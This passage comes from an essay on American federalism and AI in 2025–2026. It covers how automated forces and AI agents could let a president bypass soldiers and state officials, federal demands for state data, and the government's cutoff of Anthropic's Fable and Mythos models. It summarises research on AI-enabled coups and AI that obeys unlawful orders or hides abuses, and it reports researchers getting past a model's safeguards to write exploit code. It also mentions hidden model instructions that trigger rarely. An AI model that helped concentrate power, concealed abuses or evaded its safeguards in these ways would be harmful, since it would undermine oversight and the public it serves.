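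An army of machines that could patrol a city, control crowds and make arrests is still a forecast. It is much easier for a machine to hit a radar than to tell an armed attacker from a frightened bystander, or to hold a neighborhood for months. But such an army would weaken Madison's argument even if it were not fully autonomous, as long as it let a few people do the work of many.

Suppose that holding a city takes 4,000 soldiers, and that one soldier in ten would obey an order to shoot protesters. The commander would have only 400 willing soldiers, and the operation would fail. If 40 operators with machines could do the same job, he could choose them from those 400, and the refusal of the other 3,600 would no longer protect anyone. If the machines needed no operators, he would not need any willing soldiers. This possibility is central to recent work on AI-enabled coups.

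It would also be harder to predict the winner by counting soldiers, because the outcome would depend more on who owned the factories, software and communications.

Machines would still need mechanics, programmers and suppliers, who can refuse or quietly do poor work, though they are farther from the violence and may not know what a particular order involves. Designers could also make weapons that would not operate inside the country without separate approval from a judge or a governor. That could be more dependable than the conscience of a frightened 20-year-old soldier, but only if the president could not have the software changed. Cheap drones also help defenders. Ukraine has used them to hold off a larger army, and a state's police could buy them, although a governor who used them against national forces would be starting a civil war.

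Current law does little to prepare for this. Section 12406 limits when a president can federalize the Guard, but a president with enough machines would not need to. The Posse Comitatus Act would still cover the army's drones, but not those of civilian agencies, such as the Predators flown over Los Angeles. A president could therefore avoid both laws by giving the machines to the Department of Homeland Security.

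## 2025–2026: national dependence on state and local officials, and how AI could end it

Much of what states could still withhold from the national government in 2026 was office work, such as approving food aid, registering voters and booking prisoners into county jails. Governors command few soldiers, but states and counties employ many clerks. Madison had expected state officers to collect the national government's inland taxes. It eventually hired its own collectors, but it came to rely on state officers for much else.

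### How much of the work states do

In October 2026 the national government had about 2.07 million civilian employees outside the Postal Service, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). State governments had 5.48 million and local governments 15.18 million, or about ten for each national employee. Slightly more than half of them work in education. Without those, the ratio is

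9,835,000 ÷ 2,074,800 ≈ 4.7

This is only a rough measure of dependence. It counts firefighters and bus drivers, who do their own governments' work, and it leaves out soldiers and the national government's many contractors. But the national workforce has been shrinking. The December 2025 edition of *The Employment Situation* showed 277,000 fewer national employees than in January, a fall of 9.2 percent, and the number fell further in 2026.

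A better measure is who runs the programs:

| | Who does the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Elections** | States and about 10,000 local offices, with several hundred thousand temporary poll workers | Mostly states and localities |
| **Medicaid** | States, sometimes through counties | The national government pays at least half of most costs |
| **Food aid** | States, sometimes through counties | The national government pays for the food and part of the administration |
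| **Unemployment insurance** | States | State taxes on employers normally pay the benefits, and national money pays for administration |
| **Policing** | About 18,000 state and local agencies with more than 700,000 officers | Mostly states and localities |

The national government has about 140,000 officers of its own who can make arrests, and they work for dozens of agencies.

This dependence limits what Congress can do. In March 2020, Congress wanted to replace the wages of people who had lost work because of the pandemic. Many states' computers were too old to calculate a separate supplement for each worker, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits, and many people received more than their jobs had paid. Congress has since given the states more to do. A July 2025 law requires many adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, and states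 must start checking whether they do by January 2027.

### The power of the servant

States can use the work they do for the national government to resist that government. In *Uncooperative Federalism* (2009), Jessica Bulman-Pozen and Heather Gerken noticed that scholars who wanted states to challenge the national government thought states needed independence to do it. Scholars of joint programs knew that states sometimes resisted from inside, but treated this as a management problem. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken argued that states also have "the power of the servant", for three reasons. The national government depends on state officials. Those officials work inside the program, so they know how it runs and deal with their national counterparts all the time. They also answer to a governor and a state's voters.

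States have used this power to change or resist federal policy. Some used the freedom Congress gave them over welfare to build programs that undermined the policy they were supposed to carry out. California used its special position under the Clean Air Act to push national regulators toward stricter rules. After 2001, some states and cities considered parts of the Patriot Act, an antiterrorism law, unconstitutional and refused to help enforce them. States have similar discretion under the new Medicaid rule. Those that dislike it can look for proof of work in records they already hold, while those that like it can demand paperwork that many people will fail to send.

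Bulman-Pozen and Gerken concluded that courts committed to this kind of resistance should let the national government commandeer the states more often, because a state forced to run a program can fight over it from inside. In Hirschman's terms, they preferred voice to exit. They did not claim that resistance is always good, and the Mississippi registrars who turned Black voters away also answered to both the state and national governments.

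The power states gain by carrying out national programs lasts only as long as the national government relies on them. Gluck, in *Our [National] Federalism*, argues that states now exert much of their influence through national statutes, so this federalism comes and goes "at Congress's pleasure". Her example is insurance. In 1944 the Supreme Court held that Congress could regulate it, and a year later Congress returned it to the states, though Congress could take it back.

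In President Obama's health care law, Congress asked each state to run an online insurance marketplace but directed the national government to step in where a state would not. About three dozen states left the job to the national government. Its website crashed when it opened in October 2013, but engineers had it mostly working within two months, and the same software then served all those states. Because Congress had planned for refusals, the states that refused embarrassed the administration but gained little control over what happened next.

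### Conscripted or cut out

The anticommandeering rule bars the national government from giving orders to state legislatures or state officials. In 1997, for instance, the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that local police check the backgrounds of gun buyers. Congress may still regulate people directly, and it may offer states money for their help as long as the offer is not coercive.

*Commandeering, Coercion, and Executive Power* (Bulman-Pozen 2026) points out that this rule stops the national government from conscripting states but "does not protect them from being cut out." Judges who enforce the rule assume that the national government needs the states' help. If the national government builds its own police force, it gives the states no order that a court could strike down.

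Her example is immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has long relied on local police to identify people and hold them until its officers arrive, and many cities have refused to help. In July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion to spend over several years. ICE offered recruits signing bonuses of up to $50,000 and student loan repayment of up to $60,000, and received 220,000 applications in 2025 (GBH, *How ICE grew to be the highest-funded U.S. law enforcement agency*, 2026). In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that ICE had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to more than 22,000 in a year (Government Executive, *ICE more than doubled its workforce in 2025*, 2026). That would make it bigger than most American police departments (Mascaro, *How you, the American taxpayer, funded an army-scale supersizing of ICE*, 2026).

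The true figure may be lower. NOTUS's *New Federal Workforce Database Contradicts Noem's Claim of 12,000 New ICE Agents* cites personnel records showing 7,114 people hired and 1,746 lost since Trump took office. GBH notes that those records stopped at November 30. ICE would have had to hire nearly 4,900 people in little more than a month for the department's claim of 12,000 new officers to be right.

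Even 22,000 officers cannot replace local police across the country. The Minneapolis operation alone took thousands of officers, and the administration could not have done the same in ten cities at once. ICE also still wants local help, and by the end of 2025 more than 1,000 state and local agencies, many in Florida and Texas, had signed agreements to assist it. Where states refuse to help, the national government has done without them only in a few places at a time, and at great expense. It did this mainly by hiring people, who must be trained and paid, and who can quit.

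### From human officials to AI agents

AI could make it much easier for the national government to bypass the states. The argument is that a leader with an AI workforce would need fewer people's consent. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this argument to coups. It considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts and robots that can replace soldiers, and describes both as far beyond the AI of 2025. Replacing a benefits clerk would require much less advanced AI.

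AI may also obey orders more reliably than people do. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* lists reasons a human official might refuse an unlawful order: civil service protection for those who refuse, the risk that a later president will prosecute those who comply, and the official's own conscience. An AI system would have none of these reasons by default. Davidson and his coauthors, however, expect pressure to make government AI follow the law, but fear that a popular president could get systems that put his instructions first and make only minimal legal checks.

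A president might also use AI to control the employees who remain. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Alan Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower would give orders as president and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein thinks the real limit on presidents has been that nobody can supervise almost three million employees. He suggests that a model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against the president's wishes. In early 2025, the administration's cost-cutting team had already used an AI model to sort employees' replies to an email that offered them a chance to resign. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, replies that the bigger change will be a single model that gathers information for the president and advises him. Either use of AI would leave fewer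 people involved in the president's decisions.

AI agents would also be less likely than people to reveal abuses. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the torture at Abu Ghraib because people who knew about them spoke up. A Lawfare article predicts that the government will build its AI systems to keep secrets and will therefore give them its most controversial work.

Finally, a government could expand an AI workforce without recruiting people in the places it wants to govern. According to Rozenshtein, 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven system can do analysis that once took 2,000. As a hypothetical example, assume that benefit offices could save labor at the same rate and that each state needs 2,000 caseworkers. The national government could then run a benefits program in all fifty states with 1,000 people in one building, and would not need to hire anyone living in a state whose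 governor had told residents not to help.

These works are about presidents, generals, AI companies and national employees, and none makes an argument about the states, so applying them to states is an inference. It seems reasonable, because state officials are even harder for a president to control: he cannot fire them or read their email. *Federalism for the Worst Case* argues that independent state officials in elections, policing and prosecution block common routes to authoritarian rule, partly because the national government cannot remove them even in an emergency. A president who could use software to do these officials' work would have less need to remove them.

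Software can take over work that the national government now needs state and local officials to do. But where the law gives a decision to a state or local official, better AI does not transfer that authority to the national government.

### A cheaper replacement and a weaker threat

The earlier deterrence example shows how much a cheaper replacement could matter. With the next period weighted at 0.9, a loss of L = 2 per period made the states' threat worth 18, more than the 10 the national government stood to gain by encroaching.

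But L cannot exceed what it would cost to replace the states' work. While a replacement costs 5 per period, this limit makes no difference. If automation cuts that cost to 1, L falls to 1 as well, and the threat is worth

0.9 × 1 ÷ 0.1 = 9

which is less than the gain of 10. When the states were divided by party, the threat also fell to 9, but the other half could in principle have been won over. Here it falls to 9 even if all fifty states refuse together. If they are divided too, it falls to 4.5. Nor does automation have to replace every official, since deterrence fails once L drops below about 1.11, a cut of 45 percent.

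The time and money needed to build a replacement give states some protection. Suppose a national system costs 7 to build, in the first period after the states refuse, and 0.5 per period to run. The refusal then costs the national government

0.9 × 7 + 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 10.8

which is just enough to deter it. But if an agency has already built the system for some other reason, only the running cost is left, and the threat is worth 4.5. The states could therefore lose most of their leverage when a national agency finishes software meant to pay people faster, even if nobody intended to weaken them.

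### Benefits, elections and arrests

How far AI could replace state and local officials depends on the program. Deciding who qualifies for benefits is the easiest work to automate. AI agents can already read pay stubs, compare an application with wage records, write to applicants about missing documents and draft a decision. People are still needed to work with applicants who have no phone, no papers or a complicated household, and to hear appeals. States also hold most of the wage records, though the national government is trying to change that.

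The law protects the states' role in benefits only weakly. The food aid statute requires state employees hired on merit to certify applicants, and Medicaid runs through a plan that each state writes, but Congress could change either with an ordinary law. Congress made a similar change when it had the Social Security Administration take over cash aid for about three million old, blind or disabled people from more than a thousand state and local agencies in January 1974. The agency had to hire thousands of people, and the program's first years brought long lines and many wrong payments. Congress might expect AI agents to make most of that hiring unnecessary, though they might not prevent the wrong payments.

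Elections are much better protected because Americans mostly vote on paper, and people have to open polling places, guard the ballots and settle disputes in person. An AI agent can still compare voter rolls, flag names for removal, and write thousands of challenges to voters' registrations in an afternoon. The Constitution lets states set the rules for congressional elections unless Congress changes them, and lets state legislatures decide how to choose presidential electors, but it gives the president neither power. Courts blocked central parts of a March 2025 order in which Trump tried to make people prove their citizenship when registering to vote.

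The final count also depends on people with legal authority. A county board certifies its results, and a state official certifies the total. A president could use AI to produce a rival count or to flood the boards with complaints, but neither would produce a certified result. Congress has more lawful power than a president here, because it could take over much of the administration of congressional elections. It would then need staff or machines in every county, and AI would help more with keeping records than with running polling places.

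Software can do the office work that arrests require, such as choosing targets, finding addresses, matching faces and filling in forms. Rozenshtein imagines a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and orders action against all of them, so that officials no longer decide which cases deserve their time. But officers would still have to make each arrest in person, so a longer list of targets would not by itself produce many more arrests. The Pew Research Center estimated that 14 million people were living in the country without authorization in 2023, about 640 for each of ICE's 22,000 officers.

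But a government with good software could punish people without arresting them. In April 2025 the administration added about 6,000 living immigrants to Social Security's list of dead people, which could cut them off from jobs, benefits and bank accounts. No governor or sheriff took part in that decision, and a state could not have stopped it by closing its jails to ICE. Such penalties seem likely to grow faster than arrests because they need so few people to carry them out in person.

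The federal government would find ordinary policing harder to take over than immigration enforcement. Immigration is a federal matter, but most murders, assaults and thefts are crimes only under state law, and state prosecutors bring the cases. Congress could make more of them federal crimes, within limits that the Supreme Court still sometimes enforces. To enforce those laws, the federal government would need hundreds of thousands of officers, or robots that do not yet exist.

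### What the national government has automated so far

National agencies use a lot of AI, but mostly to help their own staff. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House told them to adopt it faster, according to DiNapoli. The Pentagon has since opened a website, GenAI.mil, where its personnel can use commercial models. Rozenshtein reported in October 2025 that agencies' uses of generative AI had increased ninefold in a year. In January 2026 Medicare, the national insurance program for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help review doctors' requests for certain treatments. A human clinician must make any decision to refuse a request.

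ICE uses AI to summarize tips from the public, and its officers have a phone app that matches faces against government databases. NBC News reported in January 2026 that an AI tool ICE used to identify recruits with police experience had selected people because the word "officer" appeared on their résumés, and that many of them went to field offices without the full training.

None of these uses let the federal government take over a program from the states. Lawfare's article acknowledges that AI has yet to transform the executive branch and that governments are slow to adopt software. Slow procurement protects states for a while, but agencies eventually adopt useful software, and a president with a friendly Congress might speed up adoption.

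Errors could also slow a national government's effort to replace state and local officials with AI. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system that accused people of fraud, and when the state reviewed some 22,000 of the automated findings, it reversed 93 percent. That system used crude rules, and current models would probably do much better. But national agencies would repeat any remaining mistake across the country, and people would challenge it in court. That would restrain a government that wants to pay the right people much more than one that wants to cut the number of people receiving benefits, because wrongful refusals save money and many of the people affected never appeal.

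It is also uncertain whether AI will obey the president. Developers cannot yet fully control their systems, so a large workforce of AI agents might fail in ways that embarrass whoever relies on it. Companies may also refuse to supply models for some purposes. According to Lawfare, the government has already tried to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against government misuse, which suggests that those safeguards were restricting it.

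Replacing state officials with software would not always reduce liberty. A machine that applied Mississippi's literacy test the same way to everyone would have treated Black voters more fairly than the registrars did. Rozenshtein accepts that automated enforcement could be more consistent, accurate and just than human enforcement, but he worries that it would give one person control of a power that millions of fallible officials now share.

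Congress can preserve some of that division by specifying in each program's statute who must make decisions. The food aid law already does this, and similar wording in other statutes would stop a president from replacing state officials with automated systems on his own authority. Such requirements would make programs slower and more expensive, and would leave some applicants dependent on state officials who may want to turn them down.

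## 2025–2026: national control of data, computing power and AI models

To decide food-aid cases with AI agents, a national agency would need the applicants' records, most of which the states hold. If it obtained them, the states could become easier to replace. States also want AI for their own offices, but they would have to get it from a few companies that the national government can pressure, which could make the states easier to threaten.

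### Data pools

American governments constantly trade records about people. In *Data Federalism* (2022), the law professor Bridget Fahey describes states and cities exchanging these records for grants, promises about policy and other records. Sometimes they form what she calls a data pool, where each government contributes its files and can use everyone else's. The police have one for arrests and fingerprints, and another, the National Directory of New Hires, combines wage and employment records from the states.

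Fahey points out that a state keeps its data after sharing it, unlike money it gives away, so sharing seems to involve little loss. Files are also worth more together, since an official can learn more from a wage record matched with a driver's license than from either alone. These pools of shared data "aggregate power and diffuse access", although federalism is supposed to divide power.

Sharing costs a state leverage, however. A governor can recall caseworkers or close a jail to immigration officers, but can't take back a file. The most a state can do is stop sending updates. If 11 percent of people move each year, as in 2024, the share still at the same address after five years is

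0.89⁵ ≈ 0.56

which leaves 44 percent of the addresses out of date. The real figure would be lower, because some people move repeatedly while others never do, and national agencies can get new addresses from tax returns. A state that stops sharing therefore regains its leverage slowly, and probably never all of it.

Congress has mostly left these exchanges to officials, who negotiate agreements with each other. States can lose badly when the other side breaks an agreement. Under President Obama's Secure Communities program, the national government asked states and cities for fingerprints and similar data on arrested immigrants and made promises about policy in return. It later dropped the promises and took the data anyway.

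Fahey and Castro Fernandez (2026), in *The Structural Law of Data*, compare data with money, land, troops and weapons, which they call "instruments of power" because a government needs them to carry out any policy. Under the Constitution, officials may not spend money until Congress appropriates it, and they must account for it afterwards. But agencies can usually collect and reuse data unless a law stops them, they arrange transfers among themselves, and nobody keeps full accounts of who holds what. The president had to ask Congress for $75 billion to expand ICE, but may need only another agency's cooperation to get the addresses ICE officers will visit.

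### Demands for state records

On March 20, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give officials chosen by him or by agency heads "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, and to share and combine those records to find waste, fraud and abuse. He also told them to seek "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive national money, including Medicaid and food aid. There is a reasonable case for some of this, because the national government pays for most of these benefits and a state can't tell from its own files whether someone is also collecting food aid in a neighboring state.

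In May 2025 the Department of Agriculture asked states for the names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers of people who had applied for food aid since 2020. More than 20 states sued, and that October a judge in San Francisco barred the department from cutting off their funding for refusing. By the end of the year nearly 30 states, most of them run by Republicans, had complied.

The states had less ability to withhold Medicaid data, because they already sent enrollees' records to the national Medicaid agency. In June 2025 the agency gave data on millions of people to the Department of Homeland Security. Twenty states sued and won an order against further sharing, but in December the judge let ICE receive basic information, such as addresses, about people in the country unlawfully. Their medical records remained off limits. The states had supplied the records to run a health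 program, and by the time they objected, they could only contest how another agency might use them.

The fight over voter records has gone much better for the states. According to the Brennan Center's *Tracker of Justice Department Requests for Voter Information* (2025), the Justice Department had asked at least 48 states for their complete voter lists by November 10, 2026. The department wanted driver's license numbers and partial Social Security numbers, which states leave out of the public version. It sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for refusing. Judges had dismissed 28 of the 31 cases, Oklahoma had settled by agreeing to hand over its list, and the cases against Hawaii and Idaho were on hold. The State Democracy Research Initiative's *Tracker* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin, found in October that no court had ruled for the department, though the department had appealed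 most of its losses.

At least 16 states handed over their full lists. Trump won all of them in 2024, but he also won Georgia, Idaho, Utah and West Virginia, which refused and were sued. A president's allies resisted more here than in most of the recent disputes, but they did not form the united front Madison expected.

The department bases its main legal claim on the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which let its lawyers inspect registration records to find officials who were turning Black voters away. National access to state records can protect people from their state governments, as it did in the 1960s. The department now says it needs the voter lists to check that states keep them accurate, and it planned to compare them with SAVE, a Homeland Security system for checking immigration status.

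On October 9, 2026, in a suit by the advocacy group Common Cause, a judge struck down the whole policy, including for states that had complied voluntarily. The Brennan Center reports that, according to internal correspondence from that summer, the Justice Department was already giving voter records to Homeland Security, which was trying to use them for immigration enforcement with an app made by the data company Palantir. A judge can order officials to delete the records, but deletion would not undo any arrests already made using them.

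In January 2026, while national officers were in Minneapolis, Attorney General Pam Bondi asked Minnesota for its voter rolls. She also asked for Medicaid and food-aid records and an end to sanctuary policies, according to OPB's *Federal judge dismisses Justice Department lawsuit seeking Oregon’s voter rolls* (2026). These subjects are largely unrelated, but the state had something the administration wanted in each.

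### Acting on people without asking a state

Suppose a woman's food-aid application lists her address and her children's names, a wage record lists her employer, and a voter list includes her date of birth and license number. A federal official with only one of these files might have to call a state agency to learn the rest, and the agency could refuse. Once a computer has joined the files through her Social Security number, the official can stop a payment, question her right to vote or send an officer to her workplace without asking anyone in her state. Joined records could also replace much of the help that local police give ICE in identifying people, but not the help they give in detaining them.

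In 1942, the army used census tables to decide which neighborhoods to clear of Japanese Americans. Linked records would supply names and home addresses as well. AI makes linking records take less labor, because it can match records with misspelled names or old addresses that once needed a clerk.

Speed would make such a system harder to stop in court. Lawfare's article on AI in the executive branch warns that AI systems could act before judges have time to intervene, leaving people to seek compensation after the harm.

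Joining records also multiplies mistakes. If a state had 10 million registered voters and 1,000 were not citizens, a check against national records that caught all 1,000 but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 citizens would flag about 11,000 people, about 10,000 of them citizens. States can catch these errors as long as their own officials decide whom to remove from the rolls. South Carolina insisted on this when it shared its voter list, and its agreement with the Justice Department says the state will confirm for itself that a voter is ineligible.

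The Supreme Court has not decided whether the anticommandeering rule lets a state refuse to hand over personal data, though Fahey argues that courts could and should adapt the rule to allow this. In the meantime, a state may be safest collecting less data. It can't be forced to share a fact it never recorded, such as an applicant's immigration status, but many programs need that fact to decide who qualifies.

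### Who controls the computers

A state that keeps its data still needs computers and models to make much use of it. So far, states own very little of the computing power for advanced AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX own much of this computing power in the United States, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent a large part of theirs. In 2025 companies owned roughly 80 percent of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers, and about three quarters of the total was in the United States.

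Lawfare's article calls AI "a centralizing technology" because a government can control data centers and model files more easily than the skills of millions of workers. The federal government can do this without owning the data centers by using export controls, which apply to sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as well as shipping it abroad.

The federal government can also use its position as a customer to influence AI models. In July 2025 Trump's order against "woke AI" told agencies to buy only language models that met his standard of ideological neutrality. In early 2026 the Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The two sides have been in court over this since.

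The Defense Production Act lets a president, in an emergency, require a company to fill national orders before its other orders. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. A president could presumably also use it to reserve computing power for the military, and a state agency that rented from the same data center would have to wait.

### The models that disappeared for three weeks

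Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for selected organizations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the company was ordered to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The order cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

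The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately and shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The company says weaker models could do the same, and that it trained a filter that blocks the method more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

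A senior administration official blamed Anthropic, saying that its "recklessness" in responding to concerns had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic has an interest in calling the flaw minor, and the government has never published its evidence, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the order was justified. Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, describes the controls as unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

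### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

Ten days before the withdrawal, Trump signed an order on advanced AI that promised cooperation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the head of the National Security Agency decide which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order says it does not authorize any licensing requirement.

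After what had happened to Anthropic, it was hard for a company to treat a government request as optional. On June 26 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The center opposes much of what Trump does, but its reasoning here is persuasive, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight will probably ask permission even if the law doesn't require it.

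The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that the public did not know which models the framework covers or who had been allowed to read it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had seen it were large, while developers of open models had mostly been left out.

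States have a stake in who counts as a trusted partner. The June order directs national officials to help state and local authorities get covered models, where appropriate, to defend their computer systems. That could help a county with two IT staff. But the Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly give early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic one, and the same discretion would let it favor Texas's security office over California's. Nothing indicates that either has happened.

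### If a state agency had depended on the model

The June withdrawal probably did little harm to state governments. Fable had been out for three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working. But consider a food-aid office that receives 2,000 applications each working day and has cut its staff because AI agents prepare most of the decisions. Without the agents, the remaining staff can handle 400 a day. The models were gone for 11 working days, so the backlog would reach

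11 × (2,000 − 400) = 17,600

That is almost nine days' work at the office's normal pace. Many ordinary applicants would still get an answer within the 30 days that national rules allow. The poorest households are entitled to help within seven days, and they would wait too long unless the staff took their cases first. If the restored system could handle 2,200 applications a day, clearing the backlog would take another 88 working days.

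An office could reduce the damage by keeping more staff than it normally needs, but it would lose much of the saving that made AI attractive. It could also try to stay connected by proving that its users were Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. This could be awkward for a state, because public hospitals employ doctors on visas, and a state that refuses to ask residents about their immigration status might have to ask before letting them use a chatbot on its benefits website.

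A president could also threaten a state with a cutoff. A state that could no longer process applications without a particular model would be vulnerable, much as Maine was when it lost food money in 2025. The legal route would be harder, because export controls target foreigners and no president has used them against a state. But the June order showed that a rule aimed at foreigners can disconnect Americans too.

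### Sharing a supplier with Washington

States and national agencies increasingly buy AI from the same companies. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered national agencies a year's use of their models for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. These prices are introductory, and the companies presumably expect to earn the money back once agencies depend on their models. Massachusetts announced in early 2026 that it would give ChatGPT to about 40,000 state employees, on terms that prevent their data from being used to train public models. Maryland has worked with Anthropic on tools that help residents apply for benefits.

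A shared supplier exposes a state to failures that have nothing to do with politics. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Some emergency call centers lost service, and Social Security closed its offices to the public for the day. In 2023 about 30 states, including some with different suppliers, made the same mistake in automatic Medicaid renewals by checking eligibility for whole households instead of for each person. Nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, lost coverage before the states restored it.

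Suppose each AI supplier fails on 1 percent of days. Whether all fifty states use one supplier or split evenly among five, an average of 0.5 states will be without service each day. But with one supplier, all fifty lose service together about 3 or 4 days a year. With five suppliers that fail independently, that would almost never happen. When states fail separately, they can lend each other staff, and people notice that something works in Ohio but not in Indiana, whereas an error that every state makes can look normal.

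Influence over how a model behaves would be the hardest danger to detect. Before the June order, the James Madison Institute, a Florida research group, warned that if the White House vets models before release, it can extract concessions from developers, and that these could begin with safety and end with limits on speech. If a developer sold the same version everywhere, as carmakers sometimes did with California's emission rules, a change made to satisfy a president would also reach state offices.

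The change could be as small as a state's assistant becoming vaguer about residents' rights when an immigration officer comes to the door, or more likely to warn voters about penalties for registering wrongly. No such case is publicly known, and a blatant one would probably leak. States could look for subtler ones by asking every new version of the model the same few thousand questions and comparing the answers. That would catch changes in the model's answers on the tested subjects, but not a hidden instruction that takes effect only in rare circumstances.

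### How a state could protect itself

Buying from several companies is the simplest protection. If each of two suppliers has an independent 5 percent chance of a cutoff in a given year, the chance of both happening in that year is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent

but a single national order could cover both, and then the chance stays close to 5 percent. The events of June 2026 suggest that the risks are linked, since the government restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold one back within two weeks. Two suppliers protect a state well against a faulty update or a feud between a president and one company, and much less well against a general policy.

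Open-weight models solve more of the problem. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work. A state with its own copy could keep using it after the federal government objected, and nobody could alter that copy from outside. However, the best open models are some months behind the best closed models and come from China, and several states have barred at least one Chinese developer's products from government devices. The state would also need computers, and if it rented them from Amazon or Microsoft, it would again depend on a large company. A model that is a few months old is good enough for reading pay stubs, but it may not be good enough for defending a voter database against hackers who have the newest model.

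Contracts can give states limited protection. A state can require its supplier to warn it before changing a model, let it keep using the old version for a time, and return its data in a format that another supplier's system can read. But a contract cannot oblige a company to disobey a lawful national order.

Courts offer less protection here than they did with voter lists. Just Security argued, probably correctly, that judges would quickly block mandatory licensing that had no basis in a statute. But the Commerce Department relied on export law, a statute that largely exempts the department's decisions from ordinary court review. Anthropic complied with the order, and the government lifted it before any court ruled on it. With GPT-5.6, the government made only a request, so a state had nothing to challenge.

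There is also a serious case for giving the national government the power to recall AI models. The spillovers and security risks that favor a national minimum standard for AI also favor a national recall power, and fifty state governments could not agree on a recall over a weekend. The critics accept much of this. The Center for American Progress writes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set by statute.

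They disagree with the administration mainly about who should check the decision. The center proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, review by judges and a possible override by Congress. Such a law could also protect state agencies by exempting them from an order or giving them time to switch to another model. An exemption would work only if companies could distinguish state caseworkers from other users, which Anthropic had no quick way to do on that Friday evening in June.

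## 2025–2026: how AI could strengthen states and local governments

A state takes a risk when it rents AI from a company that Washington can pressure, but it may gain more than it loses. State and local governments can use the same tools as the national government, and many have so little expertise that even an ordinary model could change what they can do. AI also needs land and electricity, which states and counties largely control.

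### Expertise for small governments

About three quarters of America's roughly 19,500 incorporated towns and cities have fewer than 5,000 people. Few can afford a full-time lawyer, let alone an engineer or a data analyst. When such a town has to judge a company's water study or answer a threat to cut off a grant, it hires a consultant, copies its neighbors or guesses. An AI agent could check the study's arithmetic, compare a proposed contract with ones that other towns have signed, and draft questions for the company's lawyers, probably for less than a consultant charges for an hour.

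The council of Festus, Missouri, negotiated over a $6 billion data center. According to *Which States Will Win the AI Race?*, a newsletter post that favors building data centers, the developer promised $5 million for a fire station, upgrades to the water system and yearly payments of several million dollars. The fire station money is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the project's cost, so better advice might have won the city more, but it probably wouldn't have kept the whole council in office. In April 2026 voters voted out half its members, mainly because residents felt that nobody had consulted them.

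The most valuable use of AI for states may be monitoring the federal government for the gradual encroachment that Brutus predicted. AI agents could read every new regulation, grant condition and court filing, and alert all fifty attorneys general the same morning to any that take power from the states. Small states could also afford more lawsuits if agents did the research and first drafts. But as Bednar explained, states that notice a small encroachment may still decide it isn't worth a fight.

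Evidence that AI makes governments more competent is thin so far. In a trial Pennsylvania reported on in 2025, 175 state employees estimated that ChatGPT saved them an average of 95 minutes on days they used it. But people are poor judges of the time they save, and when Britain's Department for Business and Trade tested a similar assistant, it found no solid evidence that staff had become more productive. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department whose AI model correctly flagged fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the flags and followed up late and inconsistently.

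Bullock and colleagues also cite an experiment with more than 750 management consultants. Those who used AI, in models much weaker than today's, completed 12.2 percent more tasks and did better work, but they did worse on tasks the model could not handle. Small governments are especially vulnerable to this problem, because a town without a lawyer has nobody to catch its AI's legal errors.

### Computers of their own

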